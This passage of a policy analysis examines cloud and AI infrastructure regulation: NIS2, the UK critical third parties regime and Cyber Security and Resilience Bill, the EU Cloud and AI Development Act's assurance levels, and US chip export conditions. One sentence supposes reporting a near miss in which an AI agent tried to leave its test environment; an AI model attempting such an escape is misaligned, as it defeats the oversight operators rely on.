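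But NIS2 depends on national authorities, and a cloud provider generally answers to those in the country of its main EU establishment. AWS's designated company is in Luxembourg, while Microsoft's and Google's are in Ireland, so two small countries may supervise most of the European cloud market. Member states had to pass laws implementing NIS2 by 17 October 2024, and many were late. As the European Commission points out, NIS2 deals only with technical security. The Commission wants to address foreign control through sovereignty requirements for public contracts.

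### The UK's critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury designates "critical third parties" to the financial system, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. The rules came into force on 1 January 2025 but applied to no firm until 13 July 2026, when the designations of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle took effect. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the number of designated firms to stay small.

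These companies have to test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* explains that the regulators can go further than a DORA lead overseer because they can make and enforce rules for the providers themselves. They can publicly censure a company that breaks the rules and, as a last resort, stop it from supplying financial firms.

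As in the EU, UK oversight covers only the services that matter to finance. Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026).

The UK could extend its list to AI developers. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee, which monitors the finance ministry, asked the government to designate critical AI and cloud providers. After the July designations, it said the government may also need to consider specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. If most British banks relied on one company's model to detect fraud, a failure of that model could do as much harm as a cloud outage. Designating the developer would put it under supervision for the continuity of its service to banks,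 but not for what its agents do to outsiders.

### The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK already regulates the security of cloud services under rules from 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend those rules to data centres. It resembles NIS2, but covers some data centres that NIS2 leaves out:

| | NIS2 | UK Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres that serve customers | Medium-sized and large companies | Sites of 1 megawatt or more |
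| Data centres for the owner's own use | Outside its definition of a data-centre service | Sites of 10 megawatts or more |
| First incident report | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller report | Within 72 hours, with a final report a month later | Within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | At least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for large companies | £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover in the Bill as introduced |

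Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the thresholds in megawatts. The higher one, ten megawatts, matters for AI because it could apply to a company such as Meta, which a rule about cloud services might not cover. Ten megawatts is low for AI, so the Bill would almost certainly cover a large training site in Britain, whether or not its owner rented out computing capacity. The science ministry and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would jointly supervise such a site.

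The Bill would also require reports of serious security incidents that haven't yet disrupted a service, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Such incidents could include the theft of model weights. Data-centre operators and cloud providers would have to identify customers whom an incident had probably harmed and keep them informed. An AI developer that rents data-centre space would therefore be more likely to learn of a breach from the operator.

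In October 2026 the government said it would explore ways to strengthen the Bill, and its cyber and AI security bodies began work on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The government is also considering how to identify and report near misses. A rule on near misses could require an operator to report that an agent had tried to leave its test environment, even if the firewall stopped it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October intended to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen. Secondary legislation is to provide the detail. Other late amendments would let ministers restrict high-risk suppliers, according to Townsend's *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

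None of this was law at the end of November 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Even after it passes, much will depend on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

### Enforcement so far

The financial supervisors' visible work so far has mostly been deciding which providers to oversee. No DORA penalty payment seems to have been disclosed by late November 2026, even though the lead overseer normally has to disclose every one it imposes. Perhaps the providers are cooperating. Oversight is also new. It began for the first 19 providers only around the end of 2025, and the UK made its first designations less than five months ago.

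Outsiders can't easily tell whether oversight is improving security. DORA requires public disclosure when a provider ignores a recommendation or gives a poor reason for rejecting it, but not when it promises to comply. If a provider promises to fix a dangerous weakness after an inspection, the public might not learn whether it did.

### Whether a supervisor would dare to suspend a provider

Suspension is DORA's strongest sanction, but a supervisor seems unlikely to order every bank to leave Microsoft Azure, because the order could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. The designation criteria make this problem worse, because they favour providers that customers can't easily replace. Before ordering a suspension, an authority must also consider whether it would endanger the bank's operations, which would give Microsoft a strong argument against the order.

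Among other things, DORA requires banks to have exit strategies for leaving a cloud provider and contracts that provide for a transition period. This could work for a single bank, but if many left at once, they would all need spare machines and skilled staff at the remaining providers. Three companies already dominate the European market, so a bank's plan to move to AWS, for example, would be of little use if several hundred other banks had the same plan.

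A bank has a more reliable defence if it already runs its systems on several clouds. Form3, a payments company on the UK's list, does this, according to Wraight. It could presumably lose one provider with much less disruption than a company that had only planned a move. But using several clouds costs more, and a bank has to build software that doesn't depend on one provider's tools. Supervisors who want a credible power to suspend should probably press banks to use several clouds for their most critical services first.

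Graduated orders are more promising. DORA lets authorities suspend the "use or deployment" of a service "in part", which seems to allow an order that bars a bank from putting new systems on the service but lets existing ones keep running. If the provider still refused to act, the authority could make the bank move its internal test systems off the service, then its backups, and finally its payment systems. Each step would take business from the provider without interrupting customers' card payments.

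Such orders would need coordination, since a provider could easily tolerate losing new business from a few banks in one country. The lead overseer can issue an opinion to encourage national authorities to act consistently, but the opinion is neither binding nor public. The European Central Bank is better placed to coordinate orders because it supervises the largest euro-area banks and could give many of them the same one.

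A fine for ignoring a recommendation would not disrupt the cloud services that financial firms use. EU lawmakers could extend DORA's daily penalty to cover such refusals, but the recommendations would then be binding in practice, and providers would need a full right to challenge them in court. For now, a supervisor who finds poor security can refer the matter to the NIS2 authority, which can fine the provider.

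The objection is therefore convincing about a sudden and complete suspension, but much less so about the smaller steps. Its strength also depends on what the data centre is used for. If a data centre only trains AI models, no bank customers depend on it for payments, so an authority with power over it could shut it down with much less harm to the public. The shutdown would still work as a sanction, because the developer would lose time and money.

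## The EU Cloud and AI Development Act: conditions attached to public contracts

A government can set conditions on the cloud services it buys before it signs a contract, when rejecting a provider would not interrupt any services. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would require every public body in the EU to do this. It would sort cloud services into four levels, mostly by their independence from foreign control, and set the level each public body must buy. The EU had already tried to address foreign control through security certificates, but its governments could not agree.

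### The certification scheme that stalled

The cybersecurity agency ENISA published a first draft of the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS) in December 2020. A provider that passed one audit could use the same certificate in every member state. France, supported by Italy and Spain, wanted the highest grade to also require immunity from foreign law, which in practice meant a head office in the EU and no controlling owner outside it. The Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland were among the governments that objected, partly because the rule would exclude American providers that their own businesses relied on.

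A March 2024 draft left out the immunity criteria. Within weeks, 18 European companies, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, asked governments to restore them. Nearly six years after the first draft, the EU hasn't adopted the scheme, although the European Commission expects work on it to resume.

France meanwhile had its own version in SecNumCloud, a qualification that its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants to cloud services. Since 2022 it has required the provider's head office to be in the EU and capped the stakes of shareholders from outside the EU at 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together. An American hyperscaler can't meet those limits, but it can license its software to a company that does. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology in French data centres and obtained the qualification in December 2025. This arrangement protects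 customers quite well against an American demand for their data, but less well if Google has to stop supplying updates.

The Commission drew the lesson from EUCS that cybersecurity and sovereignty need separate rules, and it left sovereignty to the new Act.

### What the US CLOUD Act does

In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and the case reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Investigators still need a legal order, which the provider can ask a court to cancel. For the content of messages, that order must be a warrant from a judge.

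Moving data to Frankfurt therefore makes no difference if the American parent company can still access it. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened.

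Technical measures can solve part of this problem. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider can hand over only unreadable data, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require the provider to be able to decrypt it. This works well for backups. Data being processed on an accelerator needs confidential computing instead, which requires the customer to trust software and chips that mostly come from American companies.

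Encryption does not protect against an order to stop the service. Such an order would rest on other laws, mainly sanctions, which bind people, so an American executive who ignored them could face prosecution however well the system was designed. Technical measures also cannot change whether a provider meets a rule about who owns it and appoints its board, even if engineers can show that the parent company is unable to read the provider's disks.

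### The criteria of the four levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria for each level. The criteria are cumulative, so a service that fails one at level 2 can't qualify for level 3.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Provider has its establishment in the EU | So do the subcontractors involved in the service | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country |
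| Customer data | Stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise | Same | Same |
| Staff and support | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | Staff and support in the EU | Staff are EU citizens |
| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | Certificate of at least "substantial" grade, where a scheme exists | Same as level 2 |
| Who checks | The provider itself | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |

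Level 4 requires full transparency and control over the supply chain, with no interference from foreign countries, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

Level 1 is mostly about location. AWS already has a company in Luxembourg and data centres in the EU, so it could probably qualify without changing its ownership. Brackett's objection that location is weak evidence of security applies fully to this level. The Commission agrees to some extent, conceding in the proposal's financial statement that keeping data in Europe has only partly met the sovereignty needs of specific uses, especially in the public sector.

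One level 1 criterion concerns vulnerability reporting rather than location. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before they are known to have been exploited. The criterion names no country, but China has had such a requirement since 2021. The criterion would probably exclude Chinese-controlled providers from all four levels, while American-controlled ones could still qualify for level 1.

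### Whether an American provider can reach level 2

At level 2 a foreign-controlled provider has to demonstrate legal, technical and organisational measures against four things:

- the owner using its control to restrict the service;
- access to customer data from abroad;
- disruption or degradation of the service from abroad;
- an obligation to enforce foreign sanctions that EU or national law doesn't recognise.

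The result of an audit could depend on how strictly the auditor interprets "prevented", which the Commission uses for both access and disruption. An auditor can test whether engineers in Seattle have accounts on the European machines, but not what the European subsidiary's directors would do if their American owner faced prosecution for letting the service continue. A strict auditor could fail every American provider on this point, while a lenient one could pass most of them.

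The Commission's position isn't consistent. In the recitals it dismisses the large providers' tailored "sovereign" offerings because they leave the core problem of foreign law unsolved, yet the level 2 criteria roughly describe what those providers are trying to offer. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report produced with the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), Zuzanna Warso (of the think tank Open Future) and Irion (2026) conclude that level 2 would still leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with American hyperscalers. That seems right, unless the Commission uses its power to tighten the criteria or the audit rules.

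Level 2 also covers software from foreign owners, even if the provider is European. The provider must list its software components, block remote functions that could disrupt the service, audit the source code of security-relevant parts and have a plan for replacing the supplier. The block extends to updates. Updates also repair security holes, so a provider that delayed each one for inspection would leave its machines exposed to ordinary criminals.

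Foreign law can reach European companies too. A French provider might receive an order under American law through its American subsidiary, so level 2 requires legal, technical and organisational separation between the two.

### Level 3 and the charge of discrimination

Level 3 excludes foreign-controlled providers but requires the same cybersecurity certificate as level 2, so a level 3 service doesn't have to be harder to break into than a level 2 service. Buyers who read the levels as grades of overall security would be mistaken, which could matter if they are worried about theft.

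Article 18 of the proposal provides a way in for providers from approved countries. A country would have to meet six conditions. It needs an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately, and it may not have measures that:

- give it control over a provider in conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data;
- compel the provider to disrupt a service or enforce sanctions that EU or national law doesn't accept;
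- impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.

It must also keep its own cloud market open to EU providers and give them equivalent access to public contracts.

The United States would struggle with the condition on sanctions, since its sanctions law does compel American companies to stop serving people on its lists. Its data-protection decision is also limited to companies that have joined a particular scheme, and the Commission would have to assess whether that suffices. Japan, Switzerland and the UK look more likely, and the Commission discussed its options with all three while preparing the proposal. Warso and Irion worry that the Commission could approve a country after the Act's adoption. They want a public consultation first and a published assessment of each condition. (The annex cites Article 19 for these approvals, which is actually the article on self-assessment, so lawmakers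 have at least one correction to make.)

Several stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's research briefing. The Commission defends it under the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which allows restrictions necessary to protect public order. The Commission can point out that American companies could still compete for any level 1 contract, that the exclusion at level 3 applies to all foreign countries, and that each country can in principle earn an exemption.

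The defence is vulnerable because the Commission's own proposal states the aim of raising European providers' market share by 2035, as well as protecting public order. Buyers of innovative cloud services and AI systems would also have to give some credit for European technology, up to a suggested 15 points out of 120 (12.5 per cent of the score). A foreign government challenging the Act could quote those passages to argue that public order is a pretext. The argument would be strongest against the bonus points and weakest where a buyer has documented a specific risk, such as the loss of a police database during a diplomatic dispute.

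None of the levels covers hardware, so a provider could qualify as fully European while running its data centres on Nvidia accelerators. Warso and Irion want the assessment to include critical hardware, because dependence on software and dependence on hardware are closely connected. They are right about the connection, but American and Chinese designers supply most of the world's AI chips, so if a hardware criterion were added today, there might be no level 3 provider able to run large AI models. The Commission leaves the risks from equipment suppliers to its separate revision of the Cybersecurity Act.

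### How a service gets its label

For level 1, the provider assesses itself and publishes a statement that it complies. It then applies for recognition to the authority in its home state, although small and medium-sized companies get recognition automatically. A public buyer would mostly be relying on the provider's own assessment.

For the higher levels, the provider hires and pays an auditor. Article 20 sets rules meant to keep the auditor independent. The audit firm must not have sold the provider other services on the same matters in the preceding 12 months and must promise not to do so in the following 12. It must not have audited the provider under the Act in the previous ten years, and its fee must not depend on the result. The auditor has access to data and premises and gives a positive or negative opinion. The provider must submit a positive opinion for yearly review by the same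 auditor or another, who can confirm or revoke it.

With a positive opinion in hand, the provider goes through the recognition procedure in Article 17:

1. The home authority has 60 days to assess the evidence. It can stop the clock, normally for up to 30 days, to ask for more.
2. If it is satisfied, it sends a draft decision and the evidence to the authorities of the other member states, which have another 60 days to object or ask questions.
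3. If no one does, all member states are deemed to agree, and the service has its label throughout the EU.
4. If one objects and the home authority stands by its draft, the objector can take the matter to the Commission, which makes a binding decision.

If both periods are used in full, the shortest route takes about four months after the audit. The Commission would list recognised services in a public register, where any revocation would stay visible for five years. European cloud companies have supported mandatory audits, partly because they hope the audits would end "sovereign-washing", according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

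### Enforcement by the provider's home state

Under Article 25, only the member state where a provider has its main establishment can enforce the rules on levels against it. The main establishment is where the provider's head office or registered office exercises the main financial functions and operational control. As with NIS2, Ireland and Luxembourg could supervise much of the market.

The home authority could inspect premises, question staff, order a provider to stop an infringement, and impose fines and daily penalties. Article 24 requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but leaves their size to each member state, with no minimum or common ceiling. One factor in setting them is the provider's turnover in the EU, whereas NIS2 fines depend on worldwide turnover. Customers can also claim compensation for losses that an infringement causes.

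Suppose a Dutch ministry discovers that a provider with its main establishment in Ireland gives support staff in India access to a level 2 service. The Dutch authority can send a reasoned request to the Irish one, which has two months to reply with its assessment and any measures it plans. If the Irish authority finds nothing wrong, the Dutch authority can't fine the provider itself. The Commission can also send a request, but it has no stronger power over the provider at this stage.

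The European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report on 11 November 2026. They argued that the proposal risks "label shopping", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. The proposal's text supports this concern. A provider can choose its auditor, and a multinational also has some freedom over where to put its European head office, so a multinational provider could look for a lenient auditor and a lenient authority. The 60-day review by other member states is a safeguard, but silence counts as consent, and an authority with few staff may not read a long audit report about a service that nobody in its country uses yet.

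The negotiators propose common EU standards and accredited auditors, so that a label means the same everywhere. This would probably do more than higher fines, because the largest ambiguity is in what "prevented" requires at level 2. Warso and Irion also want an independent board of national authorities to settle disputes instead of the Commission, which they worry is exposed to geopolitical pressure. Refusing Microsoft a label during trade talks with Washington would certainly test the Commission's ability to resist that pressure. Capacity is another concern, because the Commission plans only 25 posts for the whole Act, 15 of them filled by existing staff.

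Fines may matter less here than under financial supervision, because a provider that loses its label also loses access to contracts that require one. Similarly, a provider without FedRAMP certification loses US federal work. The public register makes the loss of a label visible to buyers in all member states at once.

### What public bodies would have to buy

Article 29 would require each member state to assess its public-sector activities within a year of the Act's entry into force and every two years after that. The state first identifies activities that help preserve public order, in areas such as health, energy, justice, policing and defence. It then assigns each one level 2, 3 or 4, considering how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign country obtained them unlawfully or if the service stopped. The Commission reviews the results and can set a different level if it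 thinks the state chose badly. An activity that has to move to another cloud service must do so within 12 months.

Article 30 turns the assessment into a purchasing duty. Activities that concern public order need a service at level 2, 3 or 4, and everything else needs level 1. A public body may depart from this "on an exceptional basis" in three cases:

- No recognised service in the register can supply what it needs and no reasonable alternative exists, provided that the body hasn't caused the shortage by drawing up the tender too narrowly.
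- It ran a similar tender within the past year and received no suitable bids.
- Compliance would mean paying a disproportionate price.

The proposal doesn't define "disproportionate", and the buyer itself decides whether the term applies. The penalties in Article 24 fall on providers, so a ministry that abused an exception would not face them. A losing bidder could challenge the contract under ordinary procurement law, but only if it noticed the abuse. Eurosmart (2026), which represents digital security companies, wants better reporting on procurement practices and on how public bodies use the levels. Such reports could also show how often buyers rely on the exceptions.

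The effect of the Act depends heavily on how much ends up at level 1. The legal text sets no quotas, although the Commission expects that most public services won't need the highest levels. Warso and Irion put the share of activities at level 1 at about 70 per cent. Großwald, citing the Financial Times, puts the most critical tier, which includes defence, at roughly 1 per cent of the public procurement market. That would leave a little under 30 per cent for the levels in between, but this is only a rough estimate because the first figure measures activities and the second measures spending.

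Warso and Irion conclude that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce dependence. About 70 per cent of activities would fall below the public-order threshold and so would never be tested for foreign access and disruption. Many of the rest could go to a hyperscaler's sovereign offering at level 2. Warso and Irion also fear that the levels will work as a ceiling. The Commission's explanatory memorandum calls level 1 a minimum, but Article 30 doesn't contain that word. A city that demanded level 3 for its school records might have to defend that requirement in court against an American bidder.

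Their case is convincing for the first years, when European providers are small and most buyers already have American contracts. It is less certain over a decade, because the level of each activity comes up for review every two years and the Commission must review the criteria at least every 18 months. A government could use these reviews to tighten the regime without a new law, or to loosen it under American pressure.

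Private companies would not have to apply the levels at first. Article 31 allows operators in sectors such as energy, transport and banking to make similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later require private companies in highly critical sectors to carry out an assessment and take measures to reduce the risks. It would do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states can block but not amend. The Commission also expects companies in regulated industries to follow the example of public buyers without being required to.

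Parliament's committees plan to vote in mid-March 2027 and the full Parliament in April, according to Matheson. Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text, so details of the levels may well change.

### A health agency rents accelerators

A national health agency might use an AI model to find tumours on chest scans and rent accelerators from an American provider. If the Act enters into force unchanged on 1 January 2028, the agency's government would have to complete its risk assessment by 1 January 2029.

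Health is one of the sectors in scope, but the government still has to decide whether reading scans helps preserve public order. If it decides that this is routine medicine, the agency needs only level 1 and can probably keep its American provider. Suppose instead that the government looks at the three factors and assigns level 3 because it finds that the scans are highly sensitive, a foreign intelligence service could use them against officials, and hospitals have too few radiologists to cope with an outage. If the 12 months for migration run from the assessment, the agency must leave its provider by 1 January 2030.

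Hospitals send the agency 24,000 scans a day, and one accelerator can read 100 an hour, or 2,400 a day. The agency needs 10 accelerators for this daily work and rents 12 to keep two in reserve. Once a year it retrains the model, which takes 500 accelerators two weeks.

The only level 3 provider with accelerators on the register has 40 available. These easily cover the daily work, so the agency has no excuse to buy that part elsewhere. Retraining takes 1,000 accelerator-weeks (500 × 2), so the 28 accelerators left over would need about 36 weeks, even if the smaller cluster were equally efficient. The agency could argue that no adequate service exists. A rival bidder could reply that a model retrained once a year can wait 36 weeks. The agency would have a better case if it had to respond within weeks to a new type of scanner that the model misreads.

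The agency could not have used the exception if it had specified a single Nvidia chip in the tender when several others could run the model, because it would have caused the shortage itself. It should instead state the result it needs, such as 24,000 scans a day with a reply to the hospital within ten minutes, and let providers propose the machines.

If the exception applies to retraining, Article 30 as drafted doesn't seem to require the agency to buy the next-best level, so the agency could legally go from level 3 to a service with no label. General data-protection law would still apply, but it is a weak substitute for a label. A careful agency would split the purchase into two contracts, keeping the daily work at level 3 and asking for level 2 for the retraining. It would also remove names and patient numbers from the scans before sending them to the retraining provider.

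If a provider's circumstances change, for example because an American fund buys it, the provider must tell its auditor and its home authority, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it to tell its customers. The agency should therefore require immediate notice in the contract, and a right to leave, if the provider loses its label. The contract should also forbid using the scans to train other AI systems. The criteria restrict foreign AI companies' use of data generated by using the service, but Warso and Irion point out that they don't clearly extend this protection to everything a customer stores.

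Even at level 3, the accelerators would probably be American. If the United States stopped exports to the provider, the 40 machines would keep processing scans, but the provider might be unable to buy replacements for any that broke. The two accelerators in reserve would then do more to keep the service running than the level 3 label would.

### The prosecutor's email and the suspended model

Supporters of the Act often cite the case of Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on him over the court's investigation of Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

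Microsoft disputes part of this, maintaining that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledges that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. In both versions, Khan lost his Microsoft account and the court as a whole kept its service. They differ on whether Microsoft cut him off or the court did so to protect everyone else's access. Later in 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

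Who disconnected the account matters much more for judging Microsoft than for judging dependence, since in either version an official in The Hague lost his email because of a decision in Washington. The case is good evidence that sanctions can interrupt a service to one person, but not that an American provider would switch off a whole government. The criterion against enforcing foreign sanctions, which starts at level 2, addresses exactly this situation, if a provider under American control can meet it. The court would not have to comply with the Act, because it is neither an EU institution nor a public body of a member state.

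The other, more recent event was the abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model around 12 June 2026, nine days after the Commission published its proposal. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* presents the suspension as a concrete demonstration of Europe's dependence, and its title links it to American bans. How much the suspension proves depends on its cause, which can't be inferred from the suspension alone. If the American government ordered it and only foreign customers lost the model, it would be stronger evidence than Khan's email, since it would have affected many users at once. If the developer withdrew the model because of a fault, American customers would have lost it too, and the suspension would show the risk of relying on a single supplier of any nationality.

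The assurance levels might not have helped in either case, because they apply to cloud services, and a European cloud can host an American model. A customer that uses a model over the internet, on machines the model's developer controls, loses access when the developer switches it off. The health agency would be safer with its own copy of the weights on the accelerators it rents, and a licence to keep using the weights after a dispute. Level 2 requires a plan for replacing foreign software if a government restricts it, but the criteria don't make clear whether a model's weights count as software.

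## US export licences: security conditions on data centres abroad

The health agency in the hypothetical case depended on American accelerators even though its cloud provider was European. The US government can use the same dependence to set security conditions on data centres abroad. It has no right to inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur, but it can refuse to license chip exports there unless the operator agrees to an inspection. It first tried this with a programme for approved data centres, then with a worldwide rule, and since 2025 mostly with individually negotiated deals.

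### How export law applies inside a foreign data centre

The legal basis for US security conditions on data centres abroad is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends listed goods abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licences.

BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, software or tools. This matters because Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's accelerators. BIS also controls re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user within the same country. A foreign operator may therefore need BIS's permission to sell its used accelerators, even to a buyer in the same country.

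The US government has the most influence over a data centre operator before the chips are delivered. Installed chips keep working after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revokes an approval, so the threat to withhold more chips matters only to an operator that wants more. Most AI companies do, because chips become outdated quickly. BIS can also keep some influence by releasing a large order in stages.

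The 2018 Act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments before making a rule. BIS used this exemption for its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which concerns chip sales to China. Under the exemption, an administration can make a rule quickly and the next can undo it just as fast.

### The 2024 programme for approved data centres

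In October 2024 BIS extended its "validated end user" scheme, which already covered trusted companies in India and China, to data centres. A validated end user is a foreign company that BIS has approved in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without a licence for each delivery.

According to the programme's text in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, applicants had to list their current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with organisations on US sanctions lists. They also had to explain who could enter the building or log in to the machines, and how much computing power each use required. US officials could visit to check for misuse and diversion. The applicant's government had to assure the US government that the technology would be used safely.

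BIS would then send an approval letter with conditions tailored to the risk, such as a cap on the computing power that the operator could provide to certain countries. Validated data centres had to report twice a year. Tailoring the conditions made the programme flexible, but an operator couldn't know before applying which conditions it would have to meet.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later, BIS wrote detailed conditions into a general rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions and quotas that depended on the destination. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not of published weights.

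BIS set the quotas in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the US think tank CSIS, converts the quotas into numbers of Nvidia H100s, then the standard AI chip.

| Destination | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the UK | No cap for companies from these countries, if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules |
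| Most other countries, including India, Poland, Malaysia and the UAE | About 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer without a licence; about 50,000 for each country in total through 2027; more for validated end users |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and also Macau | BIS presumes that it will refuse |

A country in the middle group could double its quota of 50,000 H100s if its government gave the US government security assurances. A validated company from that group had a separate quota in each country, which rose from about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027. BIS set the company quotas to keep these companies about 12 months behind the largest training clusters.

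Newer chips use up the quotas faster. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200s, or 13,000 GB300s. Counting this way made sense if the aim was to limit computing power, since a quota of 50,000 chips of any kind would have become looser with each generation. But it also meant that Poland's allowance would have fallen from 50,000 chips to 13,000 if it bought GB300s instead of H100s.

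### An operator with 100,000 accelerators

Validated end users from the United States and its close allies could build in most of the world under a single authorisation, but BIS limited where they put their computing power. Suppose an American operator owns 100,000 identical accelerators:

- It must keep at least 50,000 in the United States, because no more than 50 per cent may go abroad.
- It must keep at least 75,000 in the United States and the 18 allies together, because no more than 25 per cent may go elsewhere.
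- It may put at most 7,000 in any one of the other countries, because the limit for each is 7 per cent.

If the operator places the full 25,000 accelerators outside the allied group, it has to spread them over at least four countries, since three could take only 21,000. To put 10,000 in Malaysia, it would need about 143,000 worldwide (10,000 ÷ 0.07).

The example holds only if the chips are identical, because the percentages apply to TPP, not the number of chips. Suppose all 100,000 chips are H100s and the operator replaces its 7,000 in Malaysia with the same number of B200s, each worth about 2.3 H100s. Malaysia's share rises to about 15 per cent, twice the limit. To stay within the limit, the operator would have to upgrade its American sites at the same time.

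These limits weren't severe for the industry as a whole. CSIS cites estimates that the United States already had over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and over three quarters together with its allies. But the limits could constrain individual companies such as Oracle, whose planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have taken it over the 7 per cent limit.

### What a validated end user had to do

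BIS set out 19 numbered conditions. The main security requirements were:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Ownership | No ownership, control or influence linked to an embargoed country or Macau; no ties to their armed forces or military intelligence |
| Buildings | No windows in the server area; guards on patrol at all hours, or intrusion sensors with a response within 15 minutes |
| Cybersecurity | The standards of FedRAMP High plus nine further controls; advanced model weights on machines that hold no other organisation's data |
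| Staff | No unescorted access for anyone who has worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country or Macau |
| Supply chain | No dependence on advanced chips or network equipment from companies based in those places; guarded transport, with any theft reported to BIS within 30 days |

The rule on model weights resembles the SL5 draft's use of a slow link. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, closely reviewed interface over it. Extracting the weights over the SL5 draft's hypothetical link would take about 230 days, so this restriction would not have applied.

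BIS required the company that owned the chips to apply for approval. If another company operated them, both needed approval, so that neither could shift responsibility to the other. An independent assessor with FedRAMP High experience had to confirm each year that the data centre met the cybersecurity standard, and the operator had to account for the chips at each site twice a year. BIS could audit records and buildings, and could revoke an approval in one country or worldwide.

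One condition made the operator responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for activities that enable human rights abuses, including censorship and unlawful surveillance. But the outside assessor's yearly statement covered only the cybersecurity standard, and BIS had no equivalent assessor to check for surveillance. Enforcing this condition would therefore have depended on the operator's own monitoring and on whatever BIS found in the operator's records.

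On paper, the security conditions had all five parts of a binding condition. No operator ever had to meet them.

### Why the rule fell

BIS had postponed compliance with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and with the main security conditions until January 2026. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a simpler replacement. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

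The critics had serious arguments. Poland and the Baltic states, which had loyally supported American security policy, were in the same group as Yemen. CSIS warned that countries in the middle group might gradually build their own, less advanced AI industry outside American control. It also pointed out that the exemption for published weights would encourage them to use open models, where Chinese developers are strong.

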